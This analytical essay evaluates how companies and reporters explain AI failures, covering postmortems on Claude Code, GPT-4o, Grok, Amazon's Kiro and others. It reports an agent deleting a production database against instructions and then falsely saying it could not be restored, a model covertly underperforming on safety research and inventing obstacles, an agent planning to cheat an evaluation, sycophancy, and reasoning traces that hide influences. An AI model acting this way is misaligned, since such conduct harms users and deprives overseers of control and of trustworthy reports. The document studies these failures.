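0.30 × 0.90 ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.27 ÷ 0.284 ≈ 95%

The 90% is the same in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from making the result unlikely if the suspected cause is not the real one. The starting estimate still matters. Someone who began at 10% would reach 83% after the second test.

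The 20% in the first calculation is fairly generous because it assumes that most of the rival explanations lie outside the set of changes the engineers reversed. If the engineers were already sure that one of those changes was responsible, undoing the whole set would stop the failure 90% of the time, whichever change it was, and the probability that the suspect was the cause would stay at 30%. A postmortem that reports only "we rolled back the release and the problem went away" shows that the release was probably at fault, but not which part of it.

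A broad rollback is much better at ruling out a suspected cause than at confirming one. If the failure continues after the engineers have undone everything, the probability that the suspected change caused it falls from 30% to about 5%. If they had reversed only that change and the failure had continued, the probability would have fallen to 4%.

Even a good ablation doesn't show that a change acted alone. If OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o caused the flattery only in combination, reversing any one of them might have stopped it. An engineer who tested only one change would have strong evidence that it was necessary and might report it as the root cause. Another engineer who tested a different change could report that one with equally strong evidence.

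### Why "we could not reproduce it" is weak evidence

A bug in ordinary software often appears every time someone repeats the same steps. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can work 99 times and fail once.

If a fault appears in 1% of runs, each run has a 99% chance of missing it. A company that runs 100 tests in good faith therefore still has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing the fault. It would need 299 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

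Dividing three by the rate at which a fault appears gives the approximate number of clean runs needed to exclude it with 95% confidence. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean runs to exclude, and a product used a million times a day would fail a thousand times a day with that fault.

These figures assume that every test matches the conditions of the original failure. A fault that appears only late in a long conversation won't show up in any number of short ones. The company may also have updated the model since the complaint, in which case its engineers are testing a different system.

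By the same arithmetic, an ablation is weaker evidence when the fault is rare. Suppose the engineers undo the change they suspect, run 100 tests and see no failures. If the fault originally appeared in 1% of runs, they would get this result 37% of the time even if the change was not the cause. Using 37% instead of 2% in the earlier calculation lowers the probability that the change was the cause from 95% to about 51%. They would need 390 clean runs to reduce the chance of a coincidence to 2%.

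Outsiders may be unable to replay a run exactly when the model runs on a company's servers, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp note, and may have to compare failure rates over many attempts instead. A statement that someone "could not reproduce" a failure is weak evidence unless it gives the number of attempts, the model version and the conditions.

### A model's own account of its failure

People often ask an AI system why it failed, and reporters quote the reply. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. He had told it to change nothing without permission. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without authorisation.

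The replies also included the false claim that nobody could restore the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, in which he reported that the rollback had worked.

Some coverage repeated the false claim as fact. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the deletion could not be reversed and that the AI's own logs confirmed this. The "logs" were most likely the agent's chat messages, which Lemkin had shared as screenshots, so calling them logs makes the agent's assertion look like a record. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also reported that a rollback was impossible, but then cited Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who said the company had backups.

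The "panic" explanation deserves just as much suspicion. The agent's replies came after the event, and a model bases such replies on the conversation so far, which in this case included a good deal of anger. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked the agent for a grovelling apology letter. A person might write "I panicked" in those circumstances, and a model trained on human writing could produce the same words whether or not anything inside the system resembled panic.

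Masad instead wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database, which "should never be possible". Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. Lemkin had also complained that they weren't cleanly separated. This explanation is better supported than the panic explanation because the customer and the company agreed on it despite their different interests. It also points to a repair that would work whatever happened inside the model. The panic explanation is graded unresolved on the four-grade scale.

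Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claims about the database. That is sensible, but models accept blame very readily. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the right answers and asked each model what had led to its choices. The models blamed something external in only four sessions.

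DeepSeek V4 did worst but gave some of the most articulate explanations. It matched 23% of the answers correctly when it saw them without context, below the 33% expected from guessing. Its reported confidence averaged 88%. Afterwards, 68 of 114 explanations mentioned its own stereotyping.

Lee's study is small, using only three texts and classifying the explanations by keyword search. It also included no cases where a broken tool was at fault, so it can't show how often models' explanations wrongly blame the model. But if a model's explanation would blame the model in nearly every case, Bayes' rule implies that it should barely change the estimated probability that the model was at fault.

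Researchers disagree about whether models have any special knowledge of their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than another model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some special knowledge of itself. In another experiment, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

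### Whether reasoning traces are any better

A reasoning trace should be better evidence than a confession, because the model writes it before answering and without an angry customer asking for an apology. Researchers test traces by planting something that changes a model's answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

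Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. A second scoring method gave a different overall rate, 82.6%, for the same cases. Earlier work had found lower rates, using hints that were less explicit than Young's.

Young's rough keyword count found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers. A user's screenshot normally shows the visible answer, so press reports will often omit an influence that investigators could have found in the trace.

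Reasoning traces may be least reliable in the cases that matter most for agents, when the information that influenced an answer came through a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their political leanings. They put the same words either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if an agent had looked up the user's email. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The reasoning of all 15 models did this less often when the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

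Telling the models to credit every source did not reliably help. The gap in unrecorded influence between the two routes narrowed in seven models and widened in four. These numbers may not carry over to prompt injections, because they come from tests of preferences rather than attacks. But injected instructions usually arrive through web pages and emails, so an investigator at the travel agency shouldn't take a trace that never mentions the hidden text as proof that the text had no effect.

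Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make a reasonable case for the other side in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that an explanation is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first.

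The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy the explanations achieved. For example, if predictions were right 70% of the time without an explanation and 76% with one, the gain would be 6 points out of a possible 30, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of its decisions written by other models, even when those models were stronger.

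Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning every predictor got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of taking no active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

Mayne and colleagues' results make self-explanations worth reading for leads, but they cover short explanations of yes-or-no decisions, not an agent's account of a long session that ended badly. A lead from such an account still needs a test. The Replit agent's replies mentioned empty query results, so an investigator with access could restore the agent to the moment before the deletion, supply normal results, and count how often it still deleted the database over several hundred runs. If deletions were much rarer than with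 the empty results, the empty results were a trigger, whether or not "panicked" is an accurate description.

A reasoning trace is more informative when it contains a damaging statement than when it doesn't. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that planned in its reasoning to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests, which is good evidence of what the agent was doing. A clean trace is much weaker evidence, and Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can mislead. The model may already have chosen its answer and produced the reasoning to justify it. Generating text may help the computation even if the words don't describe it. Or the model may hide information in its choice of words.

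Each of these needs a different test. To find hidden information, for instance, researchers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model's performance drops. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests.

Traces from some of the newest models may also be less useful than the older experiments suggest. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra could complete many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind also said Gemini 4 Argon was more challenging to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic's internal tests showed improvement on one measure, as unfaithful reasoning became less common in its more powerful models. An investigator who relies on a trace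 therefore needs test results for the model that failed, because results from other models, even its predecessor, may not apply.

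## Judging a company's own postmortem

A company whose AI system failed can test its own explanation of the failure, but it also chooses which results to publish and must consider its customers and investors. Readers can check whether the company reports running such tests, although they can't repeat them.

### Six questions to ask

1. Does the company date each change? With dates, a reader can rule out any change that came after the complaints began.
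2. Does it state a mechanism? A step-by-step path from the change to the symptoms often predicts other symptoms, which users can look for.
3. Does it measure the effect? A genuine fault may be too small, or reach too few people, to explain the complaints.
4. Does it show that reversing the change cured the problem? "We reverted it" describes a repair. The evidence is what happened to the failure rate afterwards.
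5. Does it say what stays unexplained? Complicated failures usually leave some symptoms over, so an account in which everything fits deserves a second look.
6. Can anyone outside check? Version numbers, the wording of a prompt, code and raw data all help.

### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code

Through March and April 2026, developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was ignoring instructions and making more mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. Anthropic's official explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April), traces the complaints to three changes.

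| Change | In force | Purpose | Evidence of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium reasoning effort as the default, instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Shorten waits so long that the screen seemed frozen | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests; no figure |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Make idle sessions quicker and cheaper to resume | A mechanism traced through the code; no figure |
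| A limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final replies | 16 to 20 April | Make replies less wordy, especially from the new Opus 4.7 model | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic's explanation of the caching bug is its best. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made a particular edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, so they don't have to reprocess it for every request. After an idle hour the cache has expired anyway, so engineers decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back. But the code dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The requests also stopped matching the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers hit their usage limits early.

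The company also explains why nobody caught the bug sooner. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. An internal experiment with message queuing made it harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

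If the display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, the bug may have reached only a minority of users. Anthropic doesn't say how many users it reached, so a reader can't tell whether the bug caused most of the complaints or a small share.

Several weeks of testing before release had shown no decline from the length limit. During the investigation, Anthropic's engineers ran an ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place, and the engineers removed it immediately.

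A drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance. If the broader set contained 20 evaluations, and each had a 5% chance of showing such a drop when nothing was wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20). But both models dropped on the same evaluation, and if their scores vary independently, the chance of that happening on at least one of the 20 is only about 5%. The drop is probably real, though Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how noisy they are. Even if it is, a 3% drop over four days in April can't explain anything that happened in March.

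If the whole account is right, Claude Code should have worked normally between 10 and 16 April, when none of the three changes was in force. Anthropic could test this by comparing that week's usage records with those from the weeks before and after. It published no such comparison, and no quality scores from after it reversed the three changes.

### A customer's analysis of the same decline

Three weeks before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a public complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying her team had noticed the degradation "starting in February" and had searched months of logs to find out why.

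The logs belonged to a collaborator, Ben Vanik, who had Claude analyse them and write the report. He also posted the text separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude was therefore diagnosing an alleged decline in its own thinking, and it ended the report by asking Anthropic to restore its ability to think. That request is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's "panic". The counts are stronger evidence because they come from records of what the agent did.

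Those records cover 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files. Claude read 6.6 files for every one it edited between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The analysis also estimated the length of each block of Claude's reasoning from the length of a coded signature attached to it, since the two are closely correlated (0.971). By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month.

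According to the report, Anthropic reduced the model's thinking and then hid the reduction. Between 5 and 12 March, Anthropic rolled out a change that removed the reasoning text from users' transcripts, and the report claimed this rollout "correlates precisely" with the drop in quality.

Vanik's own figures don't support that. The estimated length was about 560 characters in the first days of March, before the rollout, and about 600 once it was complete. Reads per edit also fell mostly in February, from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 a week later. Hiding the reasoning made an earlier decline harder to see.

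The early baseline is also small. If 72 edits made up 6.2% of the total, the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 14,900 in the degraded one. Vanik also worked differently in the two periods, running one to three sessions at a time in February and sometimes ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The report mentions this expansion when it discusses cost but doesn't adjust the quality measures for it.

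Some of the most striking numbers are the weakest. Vanik had written a script that blocked Claude whenever it used phrases such as "good stopping point", and the report lists zero violations before 8 March and 173 in the 17 days after. But he wrote the script in response to the bad behaviour, adding each phrase after an incident. The report doesn't describe anyone running the script over the older transcripts, and unless somebody did, the zero means very little. Nobody seems to have checked the total of 173 either, since the five categories of violation add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

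The report also found that thinking varied 8.8-fold between the best and worst hours of the day, compared with 2.6-fold before the reasoning was hidden. It cited this as a sign that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy. However, the figure for the best hour is based on 13 samples, and the next best on 50. Without those two hours, the range is again 2.6-fold.

Vanik found that use of the word "simplest" in his own prompts rose by 642%, which works out to roughly 4 uses before and 19 after. *Thinking Depth Regression*, a blog post about the affair, wrongly attributes the increase to Claude's responses.

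The complaint still had a basis. The postmortem confirmed that Claude Code had faults while these users were reporting trouble, and that one of them made it lose earlier reasoning. Vanik was right to reject other users' advice to write better prompts, because no prompt could have repaired that fault. The measurements of reading and editing remain useful evidence of a change in behaviour, but the report was wrong to infer a motive from that change, because its logs couldn't show one.

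### Anthropic's first replies

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub on 6 April and then closed the issue. He also posted the reply on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and Vanik's flat estimates for early March support this. He attributed the decline in thinking to two changes. On 9 February, Claude Code adopted "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn, and in early March the default effort dropped to medium. Users who wanted more thinking could change their settings.

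The change to the default effort can't explain a decline in February, and users soon found that raising the effort didn't always help. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, a second-hand account of the GitHub thread, quotes Laurenzo as saying that no combination of effort settings had fixed the problem in her team's tests. It also reports that Cherny answered "Confirmed" when asked whether he was unaware of any internal changes that could have caused the regression. The caching bug had been live for eleven days by then, but engineers took over a week to find it, so he may well not have known about it.

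bcherny gave a more useful explanation after looking at particular cases. He reported that five transcripts submitted by one user had all used high effort, so the default effort level wasn't to blame. On the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, it had produced no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but the person who had sent the transcripts saw the same poor results as before.

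The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) lists some possible reasons for the omission: the caching bug may have made reasoning look absent, the lower effort may have contributed, or further investigation may not have supported adaptive thinking as a cause. These are all plausible, but Anthropic had publicly suggested adaptive thinking as a possible cause, so it should have reported what it concluded.

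The postmortem also omits a change to the cache. According to the same blog post, a user named Sean Swanson analysed 119,866 requests and found that the cache's usual lifetime had dropped from an hour to five minutes between 6 and 8 March. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the change was deliberate and argued that it lowered costs overall. A shorter lifetime means more cache misses, which could also use up a subscriber's limits.

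People can abandon a better explanation for a company's own simply because the company's is official. When the postmortem appeared, the blogger withdrew the earlier explanation and decided that the caching bug explained Swanson's measurements. But the bug arrived on 26 March, nearly three weeks after the shift that Swanson measured, so it could not have caused that shift.

The cause of the February decline remains unresolved. Adaptive thinking fits the dates, but so does Opus 4.6, the new model that arrived with it. Growth in Vanik's workload may have added to the effect in March. In the discussion under bcherny's reply, Vanik wrote that thinking stayed shallow even with adaptive thinking off. The most direct test would be to give Claude Code's January and February versions the same tasks, with adaptive thinking on and off, which Anthropic could do far more easily than anyone else.

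The three changes the postmortem describes are better supported and almost certainly real. Its account of the caching bug is specific enough to check. Someone could install a version older than 2.1.101, leave a session idle for an hour and watch what it sends, if the old version still works with today's servers. But the postmortem is at best an incomplete explanation of the decline Laurenzo reported. In Vanik's weekly figures, reads per edit fell from 3.2 to 2.5 around the time of the effort change and barely moved when the caching bug appeared. His data ends before the length limit was introduced.

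The press was generally too quick to accept the company's explanation as complete. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models were not to blame. That follows if Anthropic's list of causes is complete, but in the Hacker News discussion, people using Claude through other companies' tools had reported similar trouble. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, was more sceptical but used weak evidence for the decline. The security firm Veracode had found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks done by Opus 4.7, 51% by Opus 4.1 and 50% by Sonnet 4.5, but this compares different models, and the rates barely differ.

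### Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a similar account of three overlapping bugs, this time in its servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to machines set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic balanced traffic made this misrouting more common. InfoQ (2025) gives the peak as 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, in the worst hour of 31 August. A misconfiguration also corrupted some models' output from 25 August, and a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

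The measured share makes this account stronger than the one from 2026. It shows why some customers were furious while others noticed nothing, and readers can compare the date of the jump, 29 August, with the complaints. Anthropic revised the scope over time. It added the Opus 3 model to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing that engineers had identified the root causes.

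Anthropic claimed that infrastructure bugs "alone" had caused the reported problems. It's hard to see how anyone could establish that for every complaint. Willison, in *Anthropic*, also quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The denial concerns policy, so the bugs don't contradict it, but quality did vary with how Anthropic distributed its traffic.

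### OpenAI's two accounts of the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This loosely describes a mechanism but doesn't identify any particular change.

The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, came out on 2 May and revised the first. The update had combined several changes, some meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings had probably made this worse because people tend to like agreeable answers.

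The rollback suggested that the release as a whole caused the flattery, but whether the rewards were responsible is still unresolved. To test this, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the ratings, then without each of the other changes, and measure the flattery each time. OpenAI reported no such experiment in its May account.

OpenAI's statements about its decision to launch are easier to believe. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. These admissions made OpenAI look careless, so it had little reason to invent them. They also point to a problem it could fix without knowing which reward had caused the sycophancy.

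### xAI's explanations of Grok

After Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It didn't publish the wording or say who had written it, so outsiders can't check whether the change would produce the behaviour. They are even less able to check whether it was unauthorised, because that depends on who had permission inside the company. xAI started publishing Grok's prompts afterwards, which helps people check later incidents.

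In July, Grok praised Hitler on X. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, first said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July, xAI instead said that an update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. It quoted several of them, including lines telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. It also said that it had found the responsible lines through ablations.

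This account is much better than the May one because it gives the wording and describes an ablation test that could separate the effects of individual lines. It also shifted responsibility from users to the company. But xAI gave no results from the ablations, so nobody outside the company knows how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line.

xAI added that the problem was independent of the underlying language model. That goes too far, since a different model might have read the same lines and still refused to praise Hitler. Researchers could test this by giving the published lines to several models, including Grok, with the same posts to answer. If only Grok produced extremist replies, its training would be a cause too.

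### An account that names no cause

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had noticed Astra giving up on solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing the work as safety research in one version and as research to make models more capable in the other. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference between the two.

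The tasks were otherwise matched, so the comparison shows that the description of the work made a difference, but not why Astra responded to it. OpenAI reported that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results. It also said it had not found the exact cause.

OpenAI's postmortem doesn't name a root cause, but it is more informative than several that do. It traces the problem to a stage of training and gives a number that other researchers can try to reproduce. Anyone who proposes a cause now has to explain these findings, including why Sol didn't behave the same way.

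### Access against interest

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all had better evidence than their critics, but a company may not check its evidence before explaining an incident. Cherny could presumably have asked for transcripts before replying to Laurenzo. His first answer relied on general knowledge of recent changes and largely didn't apply to users already on high effort. Later the same day, after reading five transcripts, he ruled out his own explanation for those sessions. A statement from inside a company should count for more when it describes the records someone examined.

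A company has more reason to misreport some things than others. Anthropic had little to gain by making up a bug that had slipped past its own reviewers, but much more to gain by denying that it was short of computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, that it had suffered outages and tightened usage limits, and that users widely suspected it of rationing. Admitting to three bugs that it has already fixed harms a company far less than admitting that it can't serve its customers properly. An embarrassing admission is therefore good evidence of the fault it describes, but poor evidence that there isn't a more embarrassing one behind it.

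The suspicion of rationing has some basis, since all three changes of 2026 were meant to save time or tokens, the units of text that models process. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and also that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes. Both can be true if a shortage of computing power pushed engineers to economise and their changes then went wrong in different ways. In that case, the postmortem identifies the faults in the harness but not the organisational cause behind them. But users had also complained about long waits and high token use, so Anthropic would have had reasons for the changes even without a shortage. Its internal discussions of the three changes would show which pressure mattered.

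Denials need especially close reading. In 2025 Anthropic denied reducing quality because of demand. In 2026 it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, though by then it had knowingly chosen a default that had scored slightly lower in its own tests. The 2026 statement is consistent with that choice only because the model itself stayed the same. Amazon's rebuttals of press reports about its AI tools need the same close reading.

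Critics have interests too. Laurenzo and Vanik wanted more thinking for heavy users like themselves, and their report recommends selling it as a separate tier. OpenAI's revenue chief, whose memo accused Anthropic of failing to secure enough computing power, was competing for the same customers.

Publishing late also helps a company. An executive quoted by LeadDev noted that Anthropic's postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change and only days after the last fix. By then customers could no longer observe the faults and had to rely on old logs, if they had kept any. Outside assessors with access to a company's records could make customers less dependent on their own logs.

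The grades below concern what each company published. A "no" doesn't mean that the stated cause is wrong.

| Postmortem | Dates each change | States a mechanism | Measures the effect | Shows a cure by reversal | Admits what is unexplained | Open to outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, April 2025 | Partly: the release only | Partly: too much weight on short-term feedback | No | Partly: the whole release | No | Partly: users saw the rollback |
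| OpenAI, GPT-4o, May 2025 | Partly: the release only | Yes, tentatively | No | Partly: the whole release | Yes | Partly: the rollback, but not the rewards |
| xAI, Grok, May 2025 | Yes | Partly: a prompt change, wording withheld | No | Partly: the behaviour stopped | No | No |
| xAI, Grok, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: ablations without results | No | Partly: it quotes the prompt lines |
| Anthropic, server bugs, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly: the routing bug | Partly: no ongoing issues seen | No: bugs "alone" | Partly: dates and affected models |
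| Anthropic, Claude Code, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly: the length limit | Partly: an ablation of the length limit | No | Partly: version numbers and prompt wording |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | Partly: a stage of training | No: an association only | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: others can try matched tasks |

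## Choosing between "human error" and "AI error"

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon's cloud division. Amazon replied that a person had caused it. The two accounts agree on most of what happened but differ mainly over causal selection, the choice of which of several real causes to call "the" cause. A fuller record of events might therefore not end the argument.

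### How people pick one cause

*Causation in the Law* (Hart and Honoré, 1959) examines how courts and ordinary people make this choice. They look for whatever is abnormal in the setting. A house fire needs both a dropped cigarette and oxygen, but people name the cigarette as the cause because oxygen is always in the air. If a fire broke out in a factory process that normally keeps oxygen out, they would name the oxygen. They also tend to stop tracing causes back when they reach somebody's free and deliberate act, so they blame an arsonist and not the shop that sold the matches.

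Which cause people name also depends on who is speaking. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, a farmer blames a famine on drought, while an international food agency blames the government for failing to build up reserves. The agency can't prevent drought, so it treats the drought as background and names the cause that someone could have dealt with.

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) adds that "abnormal" covers breaking a rule as well as being unusual. It discusses an experiment in which administrative assistants may take a receptionist's pens and professors may not, although both often do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none to write down an important message. People mostly say that the professor caused the problem, even though it took both of them. Hitchcock and Knobe found the same pattern with a machine that short-circuits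 when two wires touch its battery together. People said the cause was the wire that was supposed to be elsewhere. Since people don't resent wires, the pattern can't be entirely about blame. Hitchcock and Knobe think it is useful to pick out causes this way because the abnormal condition is usually the best one to change.

People haven't yet agreed on what is normal for AI agents, so two engineers can accept the same log and name different causes. If an agent deletes a working system, an engineer who regards the agent as a powerful tool will think it was abnormal to give it so much access, while one who expects it to show a colleague's judgement will think the deletion was abnormal.

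*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over what the system did. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of the paper's cases is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Calling this pilot error leaves out how automation had shaped their situation.

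The idea is a useful warning, but some operators do have control. Blame can also shift from people to AI, as in some coverage of the Minab strike, where blaming "AI error" drew attention away from the people who maintained the target records.

### Amazon's outage of December 2025

According to GeekWire's summary of the Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

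Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI as the story claims". Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates the rebuttal to 20 February. GeekWire points out that the Financial Times had already printed the company's defence that this was "user error, not AI error".

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon | Status |
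| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What failed | An AWS system, in mid-December | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region of mainland China | Agreed |
| Kiro's presence | Engineers let it make changes | AI tools were in use, by coincidence | Agreed |
| Access | Engineers let it work without human intervention | A misconfigured role | Compatible |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Not confirmed |
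| The deletion | Kiro chose it | The rebuttal doesn't mention it | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| An earlier AI-related disruption | It happened | It happened outside AWS | Disputed |
| The cause | AI tools | User error | Disputed |

Amazon called the claim that a second, earlier event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so there was an event, but the newspaper may have placed it in the wrong division.

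Amazon mainly argues that the misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with "any developer tool (AI powered or not)" or with a manual action. That is a good reason to call the permission a cause, since narrower access would have stopped the deletion whoever attempted it. But Kiro may still have made a difference, because the but-for test depends on whether another tool or a person would have deleted the system, not just whether they could have. Many engineers have enough access to delete a live system, and presumably very few would do so to fix a fault.

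Amazon could find out by giving the same task and the same access to Kiro and to engineers working without it, many times, on a copy of the system. Suppose Kiro deleted the environment in 5% of runs and the engineers in 0.1%. Assuming that Kiro would also have deleted it in every case where an engineer did, the share of Kiro's deletions that would not have happened without Kiro is:

(5 − 0.1) ÷ 5 = 98%

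Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate the share of smokers' lung cancers due to smoking. If the engineers had deleted the environment in 4% of runs, the share due to Kiro would be 20%, and Amazon could fairly say that the agent had made little difference. With narrower access, nobody could have deleted anything, so the formula gives 100% for the permission. The shares for Kiro and the permission can add up to more than 100% because the outage may have needed both, so evidence that the permission was a cause isn't evidence that Kiro wasn't one.

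Amazon has published no such comparison. It told CRN, in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that the presence of AI tools was a coincidence and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Either somebody had turned that request off, somebody saw it and approved it, or the default didn't work as described, and each possibility would need a different fix. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, an extract on the news aggregator Briefly, says that Kiro normally needs two people's approval but had its operator's permissions. This account is third-hand, but it fits with Amazon's later decision to require peer review for production access.

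"User error" is an incomplete explanation on the four-grade scale. The permission problem is well supported, because Amazon admits it and the newspaper's sources give a compatible account. The claim that the cause was "not AI" is unresolved. It would be wrong if Kiro chose the deletion and an engineer would have chosen something milder. "Kiro caused the outage" is also incomplete, because it leaves out the permission problem.

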